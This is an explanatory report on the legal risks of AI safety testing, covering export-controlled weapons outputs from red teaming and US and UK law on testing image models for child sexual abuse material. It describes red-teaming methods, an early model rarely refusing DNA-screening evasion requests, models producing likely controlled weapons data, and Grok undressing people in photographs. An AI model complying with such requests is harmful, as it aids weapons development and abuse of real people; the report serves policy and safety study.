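# Handling Illegal and Export-Controlled Material in AI Safety Testing

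## Why can a safety test break the law?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can or will do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and some test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Many evaluations include red teaming, in which testers imitate a hostile user to find failures in the model's safeguards. When a red-team attempt succeeds, the model produces material it should have withheld, and the testers now have a copy. Possessing that copy can be a crime. Even when possession is legal, a US company may need a government license before a foreign colleague reads it.

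The problem grows as models learn more. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, judged that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its September report on the successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. It called this classification conservative because it was not fully confident that the model passes the threshold. It also concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot yet replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agreed with that conclusion but objected that it relies on few experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. Judgments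 this close depend on what testers can get the model to produce.

### One biological evaluation, from question to report

Outside specialists wrote many of the questions used to test Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had developed two long virology tasks with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, supplied virology questions that include images. Another SecureBio test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene-synthesis companies. Each question needs a reference answer or a scoring guide for marking, so a file of test questions may contain sensitive knowledge that a human expert wrote down before any model ran.

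The developer's evaluation staff and the contractors' specialists normally see these files. Few others do, because a leaked question can end up in training data and spoil the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, explains that two of the company's biology tests use unpublished sequences from the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics for this reason. For one of its own tests, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academic researchers had not yet shared publicly, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

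Next the team runs the model. For sessions with human testers, Anthropic mostly used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Refusals would have hidden what the model knows. Specialists in chemical and biological defense, virology and biosecurity worked through catastrophic scenarios with it, and a group of the company's science fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. Sessions like these produce prompts, model outputs, draft plans and logs of each search and tool call. The red teamers, the engineers who run the system and any colleagues who read the logs from another office all see this material.

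*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) points out that many of the leading biosecurity experts come from Canada, the UK and the European Union. It describes a red teamer in Washington who sends evaluation results to a colleague in Palo Alto who is a UK citizen. If the results contain controlled information, US law treats the message as an export to the UK, even though it never left the US.

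Software can then grade multiple-choice answers against a key, but a person has to read and grade a plan. Anthropic asked its experts to give each scenario an uplift score from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight at the level of a world-leading expert), and a feasibility score from 0 to 3. The experts disagreed about the model. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, and the median among the biology experts was 2. The experts still rated the scenarios as largely feasible.

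A grader's notes can be more sensitive than the transcript they describe, because they contain an expert's corrections. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 caught order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Without the notes, someone who obtained the transcript would have trouble telling the sound steps from the invented ones.

Graders may also come from outside the developer. For the Opus 5 tests, Anthropic sent model outputs to Dyno, which scored them with the rubric it uses for human candidates. For Mythos 5.1, the contractor Frontier Design Group ran an exercise in which biologists and language model specialists planned a defense against an imaginary crop disease, and independent experts scored the plans. This was a proxy test, which measures a worrying ability through a harmless stand-in, so its graders faced less legal risk from the material they handled.

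The last product of a safety test is the report, which informs the company's decision to release the model. The public gets a system card, a safety document that accompanies the release. The card for Mythos 5.1 gives scores, rubrics and broad descriptions of the scenarios, but not the scenarios themselves. Government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests, which create more prompts and outputs. Independent testing organizations write their own reports, and SecureBio lets the developer read its report before publication and mark confidential business information for redaction. Outside reviewers may see only public evidence, as in the review of Mythos 5.1. That review found no sign that a third party had checked the chemical and biological conclusions, and called for assessors with access to all the non-public data behind them. Giving assessors that access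 would expose the most sensitive files to more people.

Pre-release testing happens fast. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026, delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and submitted its final report on November 13, 18 days after getting access and four days before the public release. Working quickly gave OpenAI time to fix problems before release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests in a test of evading DNA screening; after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Bloomfield and colleagues note that an export authorization can take a month or more, so a team that discovered on the first day that it needed one would probably have finished testing, or given up, before the answer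 came.

### Four kinds of restriction

Two sets of US rules come up throughout this subject. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses, including know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military use.

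Export control is only one way test material can become restricted. The table lists four, and a single file can fall under several at once.

| Restriction | Example in a test | Who can permit access or sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content: a crime to make or possess, whoever holds it | A realistic sexual image of a child that an image model produces | Nobody, unless a legal defense applies |
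| Controlled information: lawful to hold, but restricted in sharing with certain people or countries | Unpublished know-how for producing a listed toxin such as ricin | BIS or DDTC, by license or other authorization |
| Classified information: secret by a government's decision or by statute | A reference answer with nuclear weapon design data from a government laboratory | The government concerned |
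| Hazardous information under company policy or contract: lawful to hold and share, but dangerous in the wrong hands | Notes on which phrasings get past a released model's safeguards | The company, or the parties to the contract |

How much good intentions help a tester varies widely across these four categories, and they help least with prohibited content. Under US federal law on CSAM, liability depends on whether a person knowingly made or possessed the image, and wanting to make a model safer is not in itself a defense.

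Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that civil liability under export law is strict. The government need not prove that anyone meant to export anything, so a safety team's honest mistake is still a violation. Criminal penalties require a willful violation, so an engineer who had no idea that a file was controlled would not face them, but one who knew a license was necessary and sent the file anyway because the safety finding was urgent could.

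Another EAR rule prohibits US persons, including citizens and permanent residents, from supporting biological weapons work anywhere in the world without authorization. The rule covers any service that they know "may assist or benefit" such work, so even careful testers cannot be sure whether eliciting weapons advice from a model counts as assisting in the design of a weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, since testing a model is a different activity from developing a weapon. They add that BIS has given no explicit guidance, and that the uncertainty alone could deter researchers.

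A safety tester without a security clearance may not read classified information, even with good intentions. Motive mainly affects the punishment. For example, the heaviest US penalties for disclosing nuclear weapons data require an intent to injure the United States or to give another country an advantage.

Motive matters most when only a company's rules are at stake. A contract binds even a well-meaning employee, but the company can forgive a breach or change the rule for the next test. It cannot forgive a violation of a statute or change the statute. A developer's written permission to share a transcript with an outside expert therefore resolves the contractual issue, but sharing the transcript may still violate export law.

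### Output that no person wrote

Text or an image without a human author can be contraband or an export because these laws mostly define material by what it is, with little regard to its origin. CSAM law in many places covers AI-generated imagery. The ITAR define "technical data", their term for controlled know-how, as information necessary for designing, producing or operating a defense article, and the EAR define "technology" similarly. Just Security concludes that a controlled schematic remains controlled whether an engineer drew it, a photocopier reproduced it or a model generated it.

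The Law Reform Institute, whose work that article presents, tested this with an expert who had previously classified items for DDTC. They asked public models from four leading US developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, without using any trick to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The result is a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to check whether the information was correct, and the classification is one expert team's judgment, not a DDTC ruling. The institute chose not to name the categories, to avoid giving others a roadmap, so its own results are an example of information that an organization restricts by choice.

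Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public, and much of what a model writes will qualify because models learn largely from public text. Some of it may not, because a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains, and answering one user does not make the information public. Because the exemption requires that information be generally available to the public, an evaluation team that keeps its results confidential to prevent misuse will usually be unable to claim it.

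Testers cannot easily know in advance what a model will tell them. Deciding whether a technical answer is controlled typically takes hours of expert analysis, and the need for a license also depends on who reads the answer and where. In a red-team session, the answer appears on the screen before that analysis can start. Models used inside a developer's offices add to the risk because, according to Just Security, they may lack the public version's safeguards and may be more capable.

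The argument that output can be controlled closely follows the wording of the regulations and is probably right, but it is harder to say how firmly the law supports it. Much of the published case for it comes from the Law Reform Institute, where two of the three people who wrote the biosecurity analysis, Khawam and Schnabel, also work. Neither BIS nor DDTC had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when the Just Security article appeared. Developers take the risk seriously. In October 2025 OpenAI complained to the White House of "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", including export controls, and asked for general authorizations that would cover CBRN tests without individual licenses.

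Classified information raises the same problem more acutely. Ordinary US classification applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would usually not cover a similar conclusion that a model reached on its own. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers data on the design of atomic weapons regardless of who produced them, an approach that lawyers call "born secret". In 1979 the government relied on the act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the appeal court never decided whether the act can lawfully cover a secret that someone works out independently.

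## Which tests for child sexual abuse material may a US developer run?

A US developer may test almost everything related to CSAM production, but it may not try to produce any. Its staff can check whether a filter catches a forbidden request, whether the training data contains abuse images, and whether a model can depict nudity. They cannot test an image model by asking it for CSAM. Even prompting a model directly for such images is illegal in the US, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn. People argue about whether to relax this rule for testers, but the rule itself is mostly clear, unlike the restrictions on biological weapons, where testers often struggle to tell whether one applies at all.

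### The federal offenses

Three sections of title 18 of the US Code matter most. Section 2256 defines "child pornography", the older statutory term for CSAM. Section 2252A makes it a crime to distribute, receive or possess that material. Section 1466A bans obscene images of minors, even if no real child appears in them. All three concern images and video, so they don't cover a chatbot's written reply, although general obscenity law can still apply to text.

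| What the image shows | Federal provision | Does the First Amendment protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Sections 2256(8)(A) and 2252A | No, not even at home |
| An identifiable real child, in an altered image | Sections 2256(8)(C) and 2252A | The Supreme Court left this open in 2002 but likened such images to records of real abuse |
| A photorealistic child who does not exist | Sections 2256(8)(B) and 2252A | Yes under a 2002 precedent, unless the image is obscene |
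| A child, real or imaginary, in an obscene image of any style | Section 1466A | No, but one appeals court protects possession at home if no real child appears |

A computer-generated image meets the section 2256(8)(B) definition if an ordinary viewer would take it for a picture of a real child. That definition excludes drawings and cartoons, but section 1466A covers them. Prosecutors using section 1466A generally have to prove obscenity. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge John Lee (2026) set out the usual test: the work appeals to prurient interest by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The possibility that a safety experiment has "scientific value" would be a poor basis for a testing program, because a jury would judge the image itself, and only after the tester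 had made it.

Both offenses require that a person act "knowingly". An engineer whose model unexpectedly produces an illegal image during an unrelated test has not knowingly made it, but knowingly possesses it after seeing it and deciding to keep it. A red teamer who sets out to elicit CSAM knows the test's purpose from the start. Attempts are also crimes, so even a request that the model refuses can expose the person who typed it to criminal liability. Receiving CSAM, or producing an obscene image under section 1466A, carries five to 20 years in prison. Simple possession carries up to 10 years, or up to 20 under section 2252A if the child in the image is under 12.

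The defenses are narrow. A defendant charged under section 2252A can try to prove that everyone in the image was an adult, or that nobody used an actual minor to produce it. The second defense is unavailable for altered images of identifiable children, and it is no defense to a charge under section 1466A. It may also be hard to prove for images made by a generative model. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford researchers had identified over 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION, a catalog of web pictures that developers used for training. Courts have yet to settle whether training on such images means that a minor was "used" to produce the output.

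A separate defense protects people who come across CSAM by accident. It applies only to possession of fewer than three images, and the person must promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement without letting anyone else see them. Red teaming fits this defense badly because testers are trying to get an image, they repeat an attack many times to measure how often it works, and colleagues review the results.

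Neither section 2252A nor section 1466A exempts research. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no federal protection existed for companies or researchers who wanted to test whether models can create CSAM. Arkansas's possession law has an exception for adversarial testing, but a state exception does not protect against federal charges.

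Kale and colleagues describe a few limited ways developers can work with existing CSAM. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that receives reports of child sexual exploitation, can give developers hashes, digital fingerprints for recognizing known images. In some cases, a company may convert CSAM found on its own platform into numerical representations and use those to train a detector. The company has to work with law enforcement or a reporting hotline to get direct access to CSAM.

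### What a successful test would trigger

Federal law requires technology platforms to report and remove CSAM that they find on their services, whether real or AI-generated, according to Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?*. Under section 2258A, a provider that actually knows of an apparent violation must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible, but it has no duty to search for violations. A company that offers a hosted model to the public probably counts as a provider. It is less clear how the duty applies to an image that the company's own employee produced in a closed test, because Congress wrote the section with customers' material in mind.

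If a red teamer nevertheless gets an image, a company that treats it as reportable must report facts about its own employee to NCMEC, which can refer the case to police. The company must then preserve what it reported for a year, a period lengthened by the REPORT Act of 2024. Section 2258B gives providers limited protection from liability for reporting and preserving, but it does not excuse eliciting the image.

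Engineers also lose most of the benefit of discovering a safeguard failure. OpenAI could study and correct the DNA-screening failure that SecureBio found in an early GPT-6.2 Astra. A CSAM tester can tell engineers that a safeguard failed, but cannot send them the image or generate a hundred more to measure the extent of the failure.

The reports would also add to a queue that is already hard to sort. According to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically working out whether it is AI-generated, so NCMEC and the police have to do it. They need to know because a real child may still be in danger. If developers began eliciting many images and reporting each one as an ordinary discovery, investigators could waste time looking for children who do not exist.

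### Are purely synthetic images protected speech?

Federal law treats synthetic images separately because the Supreme Court has based its CSAM decisions on harm to the child in the picture. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), it held that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, even if they are not obscene, because each image is a record of abuse and its circulation adds to the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish people for keeping such images at home. Under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), however, the government may not punish someone merely for possessing adult obscenity at home.

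In 1996, Congress extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appear to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because producing such an image abuses nobody and the ban covered material that was not obscene. The government had argued that offenders would use synthetic images to groom children, that the images would encourage offenders to commit abuse, and that prosecutors could not tell real images from fake ones, but the Court found these arguments insufficient. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which narrowed the definition of computer-generated images and created section 1466A, which requires obscenity for most of the images it covers.

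The prosecution of Steven Anderegg tested how that law applies to images made by modern image models. Prosecutors allege that he used Stable Diffusion, an image generator he ran on his own laptop, to make hundreds of images of children, and that he sent some to a minor over Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to a minor. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and let the others stand. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed on August 25, 2026.

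The government had conceded that the images did not depict or derive from any identifiable child, so the question on appeal was whether *Stanley* protects synthetic images as it protects adult obscenity. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a copy of the full opinion, shows that the court considered the government's reasons for an exception and found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002. The 2002 decision had left room for stronger evidence that synthetic images lead to abuse, but the government repeated its old arguments and offered no new evidence. The judges reviewed the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

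The judges expressed "some misgivings" about applying the old precedent to technology this capable, and two of the three added a concurrence asking for guidance from the Supreme Court. They also raised an argument the government had not made, that synthetic CSAM might increase demand for real CSAM if developers train models on real abuse images. That would weaken the idea that synthetic images have no victim, but the record contained too little evidence for the court to decide the point.

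The ruling changes very little for a company's safety team. It protects private possession at home, but the charges for producing and distributing the images remain. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, said in El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil* that the government can still prosecute people for making such images, downloading them from someone else or taking them out of the house. Even a red teamer working at home would have to make or receive an image before possessing it, and could still be prosecuted for that.

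Other appeals courts have upheld charges under section 1466A where the offense went beyond keeping an image. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, an Eighth Circuit opinion reproduced by Hall Approved, a jury had convicted a man of receiving obscene anime images. He argued that the law could not apply to him because the images showed no real children. The court answered that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional.

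A developer also cannot guarantee in advance that the images a test produces will depict no real child. A model may have learned from photographs of actual victims and may reproduce a recognizable face. The government made its concession in *Anderegg* after investigators had examined the images, which a tester cannot do before entering a prompt.

### What companies told Stanford's researchers

*Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) is the main study of how this legal risk affects testing. Pfefferkorn and her Stanford colleagues conducted 52 interviews between June 2024 and February 2025, mostly with people in the US. The participants included eight staff at online platforms and AI companies, nine employees of nongovernmental organizations, six current or former law enforcement officers and three staff at NCMEC. The team recruited mainly through existing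 contacts and could not get interviews with vendors that sell AI red teaming.

The team concluded that legal risk was hindering red teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI model developers. Kale and colleagues, citing the study, report that some developers avoid such testing, while others run proxy tests. The study included at most eight company interviews, which is enough to show that legal fear affects what some companies do, but too few to establish how common avoidance is or how many failures go unnoticed as a result. The absence of vendors from the study is an important gap, since a developer may hand its most sensitive tests to them.

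Public statements do little to fill that gap. Several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed in 2024 to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which call for red teaming against AI-generated CSAM. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not describe the method. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* commits the video-generation company to thorough testing "to the extent legally permissible". Companies could interpret that phrase very differently, and outsiders cannot tell how much testing it involves.

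Even specialists limit their testing because they are unsure what is legally safe. David Rust-Smith, a machine learning engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that his organization would do more red teaming of its own if it knew which parts were legally risky. Thorn waits for feedback from partners authorized to store and review CSAM, which slows its work when a detection model performs badly.

### Proposals for a safe harbor

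Pfefferkorn prefers a short federal statute protecting companies that test their models for CSAM. The Justice Department could also issue a public letter promising not to prosecute responsible testers, as it did for cybersecurity in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. An executive order could help too. But a later administration could withdraw the letter or the order at any time, so a durable safe harbor would have to come from Congress. Companies could negotiate private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn objects that this would not scale. A model developer's own promise not to sue outside testers would not help, because it does not bind prosecutors.

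OpenAI asked for executive action in October 2025. Its chief global affairs officer wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that the Justice Department should give "responsible AI companies" immunity for legitimate child safety red teaming and evaluations (Lehane, 2025). The tests would have to run under strict containment, and the department's Child Exploitation and Obscenity Section, or a similarly reputable body such as NCMEC, would have to clear the protocols first.

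Prior clearance is the most useful part of this proposal, because it would let someone outside the company reject a badly designed test before any image exists. But the request is a single bullet point in an 11-page letter that deals mainly with electricity and industrial policy. Lehane did not say what counts as a responsible company or strict containment, who would view the images, when the company would destroy them, or whether university researchers and contractors could take part. Even with a federal promise of immunity, state prosecutors could still bring charges.

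The argument became more public in January 2026, after users had Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, digitally undress people in photographs. Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree* quotes an apology from the chatbot's account that conceded a failure in safeguards and a possible violation of US CSAM law. xAI itself answered Reuters' request for comment with an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". Pfefferkorn responded with an opinion article, summarized by Newser, that called on Congress to hold immediate hearings and start work on a safe harbor for responsible CSAM testing. She compared the situation to cybersecurity, where by her account the government protected good-faith researchers only after major hacks.

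The Grok case is weaker support for a safe harbor than its timing suggests. A developer can lawfully test whether its model will undress an adult in a photograph if that adult has agreed to be the test subject, and a failure would be ample warning that the model might do the same to photographs of children. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's legal change but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor would help companies that want to test but are afraid to, but it would not lead an uninterested company to test unless lawmakers also required testing.

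### The case against an exemption

Opponents worry that offenders would pose as safety workers and use the exemption to make CSAM. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people whom a company employs or has under contract. This would exclude a stranger who claims after an arrest to have been doing research, but it would also exclude independent researchers without a corporate sponsor. It would not screen out an offender who gets hired, and Lee notes that Anderegg's résumé described a software engineer with a background in AI models. Advance approval of each protocol and a log of every session would do more to distinguish testers from offenders, because both records would exist before any dispute about motives.

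Harm to children is a more serious objection, because it applies even if every tester is honest. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) challenges the idea that synthetic material has no direct victims. It cites images of children who had not previously been abused, the revictimization of known survivors, and the use of such images in grooming and sexual extortion. Kale and colleagues add that offenders train models on existing CSAM to generate new images of specific victims. A safety test could also produce a survivor's likeness without the survivor's knowledge or consent.

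Supporters can reply that most of these harms come from circulation and use, and that an image that never leaves a sealed system and is soon destroyed cannot be used to groom or blackmail anyone. This reply depends entirely on containment working. It is persuasive for purely synthetic images but weaker for a recognizable child, because the test has depicted that child in abuse whether or not anyone sees the result. An exemption could reduce this problem by excluding models that developers have reason to think learned from CSAM, although those may be the models that most need testing.

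Testing can harm the testers. Kale and colleagues warn of trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among people exposed to CSAM. Automatic classifiers could do much of the scoring, but people would still have to check the classifiers.

The last objection is political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she had encountered a view in Congress that Big Tech deserves punishment and that making red teaming safer for AI companies would "just" help it. Dislike of these companies is a weak argument against a measure that might protect children, but it may be a reason to attach obligations to the legal protection, such as a duty to fix problems found in testing.

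How much an exemption would achieve depends on how many failures only a direct test can reveal, and nobody has measured this. Estimates of the wider problem vary with what people count. Kale and colleagues cite more than 440,000 reports to NCMEC of AI-generated material related to child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2025. The *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts judged to show realistic child sexual abuse in all of 2025. The second figure is firmer but covers less, because it includes only material the foundation's staff have assessed. Neither figure separates images made with mainstream commercial models, which a US safe harbor would mostly affect, from images made with open models that offenders have modified.

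### Lawful substitutes and what they miss

Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, recommends tests that reflect how bad actors misuse systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". In practice, developers combine several partial checks.

**Text-only tests.** A team can disconnect the image generator, run written requests through the filter that screens prompts, and count how many the filter catches. The legal risk is low because this set-up can't produce an image. Testers can also check whether a chatbot refuses to help with grooming or sexual extortion. They still need care with written sexual content about minors, because of obscenity law. The filter test doesn't show what the generator would do with a request that got through. Developers also have few realistic examples to work with, and Kale and colleagues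 describe reliable detection under those conditions as an unsolved problem. For an open model, which anyone can download and run, a good filter score offers little reassurance because the user can remove the filter.

**A developer can lawfully test for sexual content and for depictions of children separately.** It can ask the model for ordinary pictures of children and for sexual images of adults, and never ask for the combination. Thorn advises treating a model that can depict both a child and a nude adult as capable of producing sexual images of children. If the model has both abilities, the developer has good reason to strengthen its safeguards or remove one of the two abilities.

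Kale and colleagues tested the underlying idea with harmless features. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture showing both. The models could still generate blond people in glasses once the training data passed a critical amount. This supports Thorn's caution, but hair color and glasses are easy to combine, so the result is weak evidence of how often a commercial model with several layers of safeguards would fail. Separate checks show that a danger is plausible but don't measure its rate, which a developer needs to compare two versions of a safeguard.

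**Training-data screening.** Developers can avoid websites known to host CSAM, compare images against NCMEC's hashes and use classifiers to look for uncatalogued material. Some also remove adult sexual content so that the model is less able to combine it with images of children. Runway uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content involving minors or adults out of its training data. Screening is the only substitute that addresses the cause, and it protects real victims whatever the model later does.

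Hash matching misses new images, and classifiers make mistakes. Partial removal may also achieve less than its percentage suggests. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary research in which her team filtered out about 94 percent of the images of children in a training set. The model could still produce a child wearing glasses, which the researchers used as a stand-in for nudity. Kale and colleagues consider it an open problem whether even 99.9 percent removal would prevent a model from learning to generate CSAM. Screening also can't stop offenders from training an open model on their own material after its release.

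A developer can work with experts on offender behavior and can ask a hotline for secure, limited access to CSAM to build better detection tools. Thorn offers expertise but is not authorized to hold the material. NCMEC may hold it, but Kale and colleagues conclude that hotlines cannot directly assess whether a generative model can produce CSAM. They say that only law enforcement may generate such images, and that police agencies may lack the budget or technical skill to evaluate models. They recommend that policymakers create a way for vetted institutions to run these evaluations securely. This would be closer to the UK's statutory defense for authorized testers than to the immunity that OpenAI requested.

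## Who may run those tests in the UK and the European Union?

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets UK ministers create a legal defense for approved testers who try to make an AI model produce CSAM. That power took effect on June 29, 2026, but testers cannot use the defense until ministers write regulations. By mid-November, the government did not appear to have written any regulations or approved any testers. Until it does, an AI company in London faces much the same legal risk as one in San Francisco. EU law mostly leaves national governments to decide who may run these tests.

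### Which UK offenses could a tester commit?

The main UK offenses are older than generative AI. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it a crime to take, make, distribute or show an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994 Parliament extended it to "pseudo-photographs", images that appear to be photographs, however they were made. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes possession a separate offense. Vicky Lankester, a lawyer interviewed for *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, explains that it does not matter whether the picture came from a camera or an AI model.

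Other images fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which bans possession of "prohibited images" of children. Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* gives cartoons and computer graphics that do not look like photographs as examples. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer also interviewed for the earlier article, thinks it is unclear which of the two laws covers some AI images, because they are highly realistic but still recognizably synthetic. That uncertainty matters to a prosecutor choosing a charge, but it does not help a tester much, since keeping the image may be a crime under either law.

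UK law is stricter than US law on purely synthetic images. Prosecutors only have to show that a pseudo-photograph is indecent, not that it is obscene, and the UK has no equivalent of the US appeal court's protection for private possession at home.

Tests involving adults can also be illegal. On February 6, 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought into force the offenses of creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent and asking someone else to create one. A test that uses photographs of a consenting adult avoids both offenses.

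In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explained the new power to Parliament, the Home Office conceded that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested for CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. It added that developers therefore could not tell when safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

### The new offense on image generators

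Some offenders retrain ordinary AI models on abuse material and use them to make images. Those images were already illegal in the UK, but the retrained models were not, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The factsheet cites a web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, that linked to models with the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also reports that the foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385 percent, which implies 13 the year before.

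Section 72 of the act makes it an offense in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". This means anything made or adapted to create CSAM or help create it, including a program, an electronic file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offenses for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

The government promises in the factsheet that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers". This is believable for developers of general-purpose models, which nobody designed to produce CSAM, but some safety tests come closer to the wording of the offense. To learn how easily an offender could modify an open model, a red team might have to modify a copy for the forbidden purpose. The offense could arguably also cover a collection of prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, because the definition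 includes electronic information that helps create the images.

Section 75 extends the existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to guidance on creating AI-generated CSAM, and a red team's detailed notes on a successful attack might count as such guidance. The Scottish version, in section 76, lets a defendant prove a legitimate reason for having the material, but it would be risky for a company to base a testing program on that defense.

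Section 72 has its own defenses, which protect the intelligence agencies and also protect Ofcom, the communications regulator, when it carries out its online safety functions. People who assist Ofcom with this work can use the defense too, so an outside laboratory could hold an image generator for Ofcom without separate approval from a minister. Anyone else may try to prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester has a reasonable argument for this defense, but would have to make it after being charged, and winning would not settle a separate charge over the images themselves.

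### How the technology testing defense works

Sections 111 and 112 set out the new power. The Secretary of State, in practice probably the Home Secretary, must first write regulations. The minister must consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their powers. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before they become law.

The minister can then authorize "persons" to carry out testing, and the act does not limit them to any profession, nationality or type of organization. The Home Office wrote in its memorandum that the minister could authorize people inside government, so UK AISI would be eligible. *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, a news report reposted by Briefly, describes a plan to designate AI companies and child safety organizations. Parliament would not vote on individual authorizations,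 because the Home Office wanted to approve new testers quickly and avoid a gap in testing each time the list changed.

An authorized tester could do two kinds of work. The first is investigating whether somebody made or adapted a tool to produce illegal material, as when an expert examines an offender's modified model. The second is checking whether a tool can produce such material at all, as when a developer tests its own product before release.

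The defense can also cover activities "in connection with" a test, such as storing the output, showing it to a reviewer or sending it to a colleague, each of which could otherwise be an offense. It should also cover repeating the test after a repair. It less clearly covers using the resulting images to train a detection system, because the act defines the permitted purpose as testing what a technology can do.

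Section 112 lists the offenses that the regulations may cover. The table shows the main ones for England and Wales, and some closely related offenses that are not on the list.

| Type of material | Offenses the defense may cover | Related offenses not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs; possessing prohibited images; image generators; "paedophile manuals" | Possessing or publishing pornography in which someone is, or pretends to be, under 16 |
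| Extreme pornography | Possessing extreme pornographic images; possessing or publishing images of strangulation or suffocation | Possessing or publishing pornography showing sex between relatives |
| Intimate images of adults without consent | Sharing a real or fake image; creating a fake one; asking someone to create one | Making or supplying a "nudification" tool |

Even a careful tester could commit one of the omitted offenses. The pornography offenses in the right-hand column took effect on November 6, 2026, and apply to AI-generated images that a reasonable person would think show real people, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). They include a defense for people with a legitimate reason to possess the image. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on another set of new offenses, which cover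 nudification tools. A minister can add to the list in section 112 through further regulations, again with Parliament's approval.

Coverage also varies within the UK. The list for Northern Ireland has no offense specific to intimate images of adults. The list for Scotland includes disclosing a real intimate image but not creating a fake one. A company with staff in London and Edinburgh would have to check both lists before sharing results between the two offices.

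### Conditions and breaches

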